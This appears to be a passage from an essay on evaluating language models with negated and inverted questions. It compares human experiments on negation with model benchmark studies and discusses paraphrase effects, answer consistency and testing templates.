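Psychologists began testing people on negative sentences in the 1950s. *Peter Wason (1924–2003)* (Evans and Johnson-Laird, 2003) describes the early experiments of Wason, a British psychologist. In 1959, he found that people completed affirmative sentences about simple displays faster than negative ones. A better-controlled study in 1961 used sentences such as "__ is not an odd number" and found the same. People who could explain their method said they got rid of the negative, either by reading "not odd" as "even" or by ignoring "not" and then reversing their answer.

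In 1972, the psychologists Herbert Clark and William Chase timed people as they judged whether sentences such as "star is above plus" and "star isn't above plus" were true of a picture. According to a summary by Psychology Software Tools, people judged the affirmative sentence faster than the negated one, and sentences with "above" faster than those with "below".

Those results concern speed, but an inversion gap is a difference in accuracy. *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships* (MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews, 1978) reported both speed and accuracy for 70 university students. Each student read a sentence, pressed a button to see a picture of a star and a plus sign, and then pressed True or False. The table shows the results, using a picture with the star on top as an example. Each row also includes equivalent sentences with "below".

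| Sentence | Right answer | Errors | Time to judge the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star is above plus | True | 7.0% | 0.77 seconds |
| Plus is above star | False | 7.9% | 0.97 seconds |
| Star is not above plus | False | 9.8% | 1.20 seconds |
| Plus is not above star | True | 13.2% | 1.17 seconds |

The students averaged 92.6% accuracy on the affirmative sentences and 88.5% on the negative ones, an inversion gap of about 4 points. They surely understood the word "not", so the premise that understanding leaves no gap is false. They were instructed to go as quickly as they could without making errors, and the gap might have been smaller if they had taken their time.

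We can still hold the weaker premise that people who understand a question answer its inverse nearly as well. Judging a model by this premise requires human scores on the same questions. A model's gap of 5 points might be no larger than a hurried student's, but a gap of 40 points would be hard to explain by haste.

#### Why negatives are harder

*Verifying Negative Sentences* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of judging whether a negative sentence is true. One is to judge the positive version and then reverse the answer. The other is to work out what would make the negative sentence true and look for that. The second method is easier when there is only one alternative. A door that is not closed must be open, but a coat that is not red could be any other color.

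A person can get an inverted question wrong by judging the positive version and forgetting to reverse the answer. Models make the same error when they answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" A single error of this kind is therefore poor evidence that a reader doesn't know what "not" means, but how often the error happens is more informative. The shared error doesn't show that models and people go through the same steps.

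Context also affects how hard negation is to process. People normally use a negative sentence to correct something the listener might believe. In a 1965 experiment, Wason found that people completed "Circle No. 7 is not red" faster when the other circles were red. *Contrary to Expectations*, a study of how context affects negation, notes that people make more errors and take longer with negative sentences than with affirmative ones when the sentences appear out of context. In a suitable context, the difference shrinks and sometimes disappears. Most negated test questions have no such context, so they test models under the conditions that people find hardest.

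#### Simple swaps

Defenders of the original argument can reply that this evidence is mostly about "not", whereas PROST swaps "most" for "least", and a competent reader should have no trouble with either of those words.

The experiment with the star and the plus sign gives this reply some support, because "below" is a simple swap for "above". MacLeod and colleagues found that students took 1.92 seconds to read sentences with "below" and 1.86 seconds to read those with "above". Students also took about 0.06 seconds longer to judge the picture when the sentence used "below". The paper doesn't report separate error rates for the two words, but such a small delay gives no reason to expect a large loss of accuracy, especially without time pressure.

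The reply is therefore strong for clean pairs such as "farthest north" and "farthest south", but weaker when the inverse also requires different knowledge. For example, it may be easier to pick out one fragile object among three sturdy ones than one sturdy object among three fragile ones. People also scored lower on the items that Gardner and colleagues edited by hand, so it is safest to test people on both versions, even when the swap looks trivial.

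### Having an ability and showing it on a test

A model might also do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists call the ability "competence" and the test result "performance". A student who knows the answer but ticks the wrong box has the competence but still loses the point. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, argued that researchers should make the same allowance for machines.

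Unequal test conditions can create a misleading difference between people and models. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2022) re-examined a claim that models were worse than people at sentences with clauses inside other clauses. The people had received instructions and training, and the models had not. Given a short prompt with examples, large models did better than the people had. The students in the star-and-plus experiment had help too, with 32 practice trials and feedback after every trial on whether they were right. Most inversion tests give a model one attempt and no feedback.

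Time to think can also matter. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw each sentence five seconds before the picture and judged negative sentences as quickly as affirmative ones, presumably because they had already worked out what to look for. Written reasoning may give a model a similar chance to prepare, which would help explain why it improved one early model's performance so much on the negated questions in NeQA.

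A final answer can also be a misleading measure of how well a model solved a problem. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave five models 300 short logic problems, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was true or false. Trained students then checked the written reasoning and counted it as correct only if every step was right. The table shows the results for two of the models, tested in late 2024.

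| Model | Right answer | Correct final answers | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | True | 16% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | False | 93% | 54% |
| Gemma 7B | True | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | False | 19% | 3% |

GPT-3.5's reasoning was about equally good whether the proposed answer was true or false, so most of the 76-point difference in its final answers came from a preference for answering "False". When the right answer was "True", it reasoned correctly and still chose wrongly in at least 32% of cases. The final answers alone would suggest that it could solve these problems only when the proposed answer was false.

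Final answers can also make a model look better than it is. Gemma 7B was right 99% of the time when the answer was "True", but at least two thirds of those correct answers came with faulty reasoning.

The distinction between competence and performance could be used to excuse any failure. Someone who says that a model has a hidden ability should therefore name the obstacle that keeps the model from showing it, and predict what will happen when that obstacle is removed. If the obstacle is having to answer at once, the gap should shrink when the model reasons first. If it is the answer format, the gap should shrink when the model replies in a full sentence. If neither change helps, the simpler explanation is that the model lacks the ability.

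### How much of a gap comes from rewording

An inverse question changes the wording as well as the direction, and a model may do worse on any unfamiliar wording. Testing the model on a paraphrase with the same direction as the original question helps separate the two effects.

| Version | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which of these cities is farthest north? | 90% |
| Same direction, reworded | Which of these cities is nearest the North Pole? | 87% |
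| Inverse | Which of these cities is farthest south? | 72% |

The inversion gap is 18 points. Rewording the question without changing its direction lowered the score by 3 points, so rewording alone could account for about 3 of the 18, and the other 15 need a different explanation.

This subtraction is only an estimate, because it assumes that the paraphrase is as unfamiliar to the model as the inverse, which a tester can't know for certain. Using several paraphrases makes the estimate less dependent on one sentence. A tester can also reword the inverse, as in "Which of these cities is nearest the South Pole?" If accuracy stays near 72%, the phrase "farthest south" is probably not the problem.

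*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of rewording about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, with instructions to keep the meaning and avoid negations. The researchers then tested 34 models on all the versions.

Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower, five about the same and one higher. Even very small drops count as lower scores here, because an average over thousands of questions hardly changes from one set of paraphrases to another. The paper gives no overall figure, but its published averages suggest a drop of roughly 1 to 5 points, depending on whether each question or each benchmark counts equally. That is in line with the small changes Faghih and colleagues found.

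Rewording could therefore account for all of a 4-point inversion gap, but probably not for most of an 18-point one. Some of the drop may come from paraphrases that accidentally changed the question, which would make a model look less reliable than it is. Lunardi and colleagues checked the paraphrases mainly by looking for suspicious patterns in the models' scores, and they acknowledge that the paraphrases still need checking by hand.

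They also suggest that models may have seen the original wording of older benchmarks during training. Drops were somewhat more common on older benchmarks, which fits this explanation, but with only six benchmarks the pattern was not statistically significant.

### Two readings of the remaining gap

A skeptic would say that the other 15 points are evidence that the model matches questions to familiar answers. On this view, the word "south" has too little influence on the answer, and the model scores well on the original questions because the benchmark's wording happens to match its habits.

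On a more favorable reading, the model understands the questions but sometimes slips, as the students did. The invented scores rule out the most extreme skeptical view, that the model ignores the direction word. They add up to 162%, so the model must have answered both questions correctly in at least 62% of the pairs, which it could not have done without using that word.

The skeptic can still argue that the model follows the direction only for familiar cities. A tester can check this from the pattern of errors. If the errors are occasional slips, they should be spread across the questions and become rarer when the model reasons first. If the model depends on familiar examples, the errors should be concentrated among less familiar cities, even after allowing for how well the model knows their locations.

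The skeptical reading fits many of the older results well, such as the GPT-3 and OPT scores on negated instructions.

Results for recent models are more mixed. GPT-5.4 handled nearly all of Gu and Chen's questions with a single negation, but GPT-5.6 Luna missed about half of those that Yoon and colleagues asked. The tests used different questions and models, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest it is more accurate to say which inversions a model can follow, and under what conditions, than to say that it does or doesn't understand questions.

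### Why the absence of a gap does not show understanding

A model with no gap may still not understand the question, even if everyone who understands it would have no gap. In the same way, someone who lives in France may not live in Paris, even though everyone who lives in Paris lives in France.

A model can have no gap because it guesses, answers Yes to everything, or happens to make as many errors on one version as on the other. Pair accuracy exposes many of these cases. Two studies from 2026 show how easily an average can hide changes in individual answers, even in strong models.

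#### Irrelevant text

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The strings contained no information about the answers, so ideally they would make no difference. They asked each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without, and adjusted the measures of change for random variation. The table shows some of the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

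| Model | Accuracy without the extra text | Change in average accuracy | Average change per question, ignoring direction | Average fall on the worst-affected tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 points | 2.4 points | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 points | 4.6 points | 26.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 points | 4.3 points | 19.7 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 points | 8.3 points | 47.3 points |

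GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, because gains on some questions made up for losses on others. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, its accuracy fell by an average of nearly 20 points. GPT-5.5 was much steadier, so this kind of instability is not inevitable.

The affected questions differed from model to model, with almost no correlation between models. Questions that independent judges considered ambiguous were no more likely to be affected. But a model's answers tended to change more on questions it had answered inconsistently without the extra text. A tester therefore can't find the unstable questions just by reading them, and has to ask the model each one several times.

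#### Option order

In their August 2026 study of option order, Hanna and Feng tested Llama 3.1 8B and three models that were more accurate than it. They put the options of each MMLU question in four orders. Across these orders, GPT-4.1 mini gave more than one answer to 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 23% and Qwen 2.5 7B to 31%.

In another method, the model answered in its own words, and a language model then matched the reply to one of the options. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the share of questions with changing answers by 7.6 points. Accuracy changed by only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed the improvement in consistency.

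Another version used a program to pick the option whose text was most similar to the model's reply. The order of the options could not affect the program's choice, so the answers never changed when the options were reordered. But accuracy fell sharply, because the program often failed to match a reply to the right option. Since the method guaranteed consistent answers, their consistency does not show how well the model understood the questions.

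Some of the weakest models that Lunardi and colleagues tested were also very consistent. Six of them had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%. Most likely, each chose the same option number every time. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters, but more accurate among larger ones.

#### A baseline for changed answers

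These results also affect how testers should read discordant pairs, in which a model gets only one of two questions right. Suppose 22% of a model's original and inverse pairs are discordant. If only 4% of its original and paraphrase pairs are discordant, the change of direction probably causes most of the discordance in the inverse pairs. If 20% of the paraphrase pairs are discordant, the model is unstable whatever the tester changes, and inversion adds very little to that instability.

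The background rate can be high. On average, the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions when each was worded six ways. A single paraphrase would produce fewer changes, so a fair comparison uses one paraphrase for each inverse.

### Training on inverted questions

A developer can narrow or close an inversion gap by training a model on inverted questions, as Tafjord and colleagues did with BERT. A closed gap doesn't show whether the model has learned to follow the direction of questions in general or only to handle the kind it saw in training.

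Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of questions that each ask which of four cities is farthest north or south, with the cities always drawn from the same 20. The model could learn two rankings, one for sentences containing "north" and one for sentences containing "south". It would then score 100% on both versions but might still fail if asked which city is smallest. This can also happen by accident, because questions from a public benchmark can end up in the training data.

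PROST provides some evidence that training on one test may not help with a similar one. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained UnifiedQA on PIQA, which also covers everyday physical reasoning, and the model's PROST score fell. They suggest that the model learned more about PIQA's format, style and vocabulary than about the ideas the two benchmarks share. The difference in format alone may explain the drop, since PIQA questions have two options and PROST questions have four.

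To find out what a model has learned, a tester can write new templates that change one thing at a time. Such templates would suit the model trained on 20 cities.

| What changes | Fresh question | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The cities | "Which of these is farthest south?", with four new cities | The model memorized the order of the original 20 |
| The wording | "Which of these cities is nearest the South Pole?" | It learned to respond to one phrase |
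| The subject | "Which of these cities has the smallest population?" | It learned about north and south, but not about following a direction in general |
| The number of reversals | "Oslo or Cairo: which is not the one farther south?" | It switches its answer once, however many reversals there are |
| The role of the word "south" | "A visitor from the south asks which of these cities is farthest north." | The word "south" triggers a southern answer, even when the question asks for the north |

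The question about the visitor is especially useful because it contains the word "south" but has the same answer as the original. A model that has learned to switch its answer whenever "south" appears will get this question wrong.

Testers should also pair each new inverted question with its original. A model that can't name the smallest city may lack the population data, so testers should check whether it can name the largest. They should keep some templates private, since published ones could end up in the next model's training data.

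A model trained on inverted questions may still understand them. Children also learn what "least" means from examples, and we don't usually consider their understanding less real for it. The important question is how far the learning carries over, which an overall score may not show. For example, the two Gemma models that Yoon and colleagues trained on negated facts did about equally well overall, although one of them relied on stock replies.
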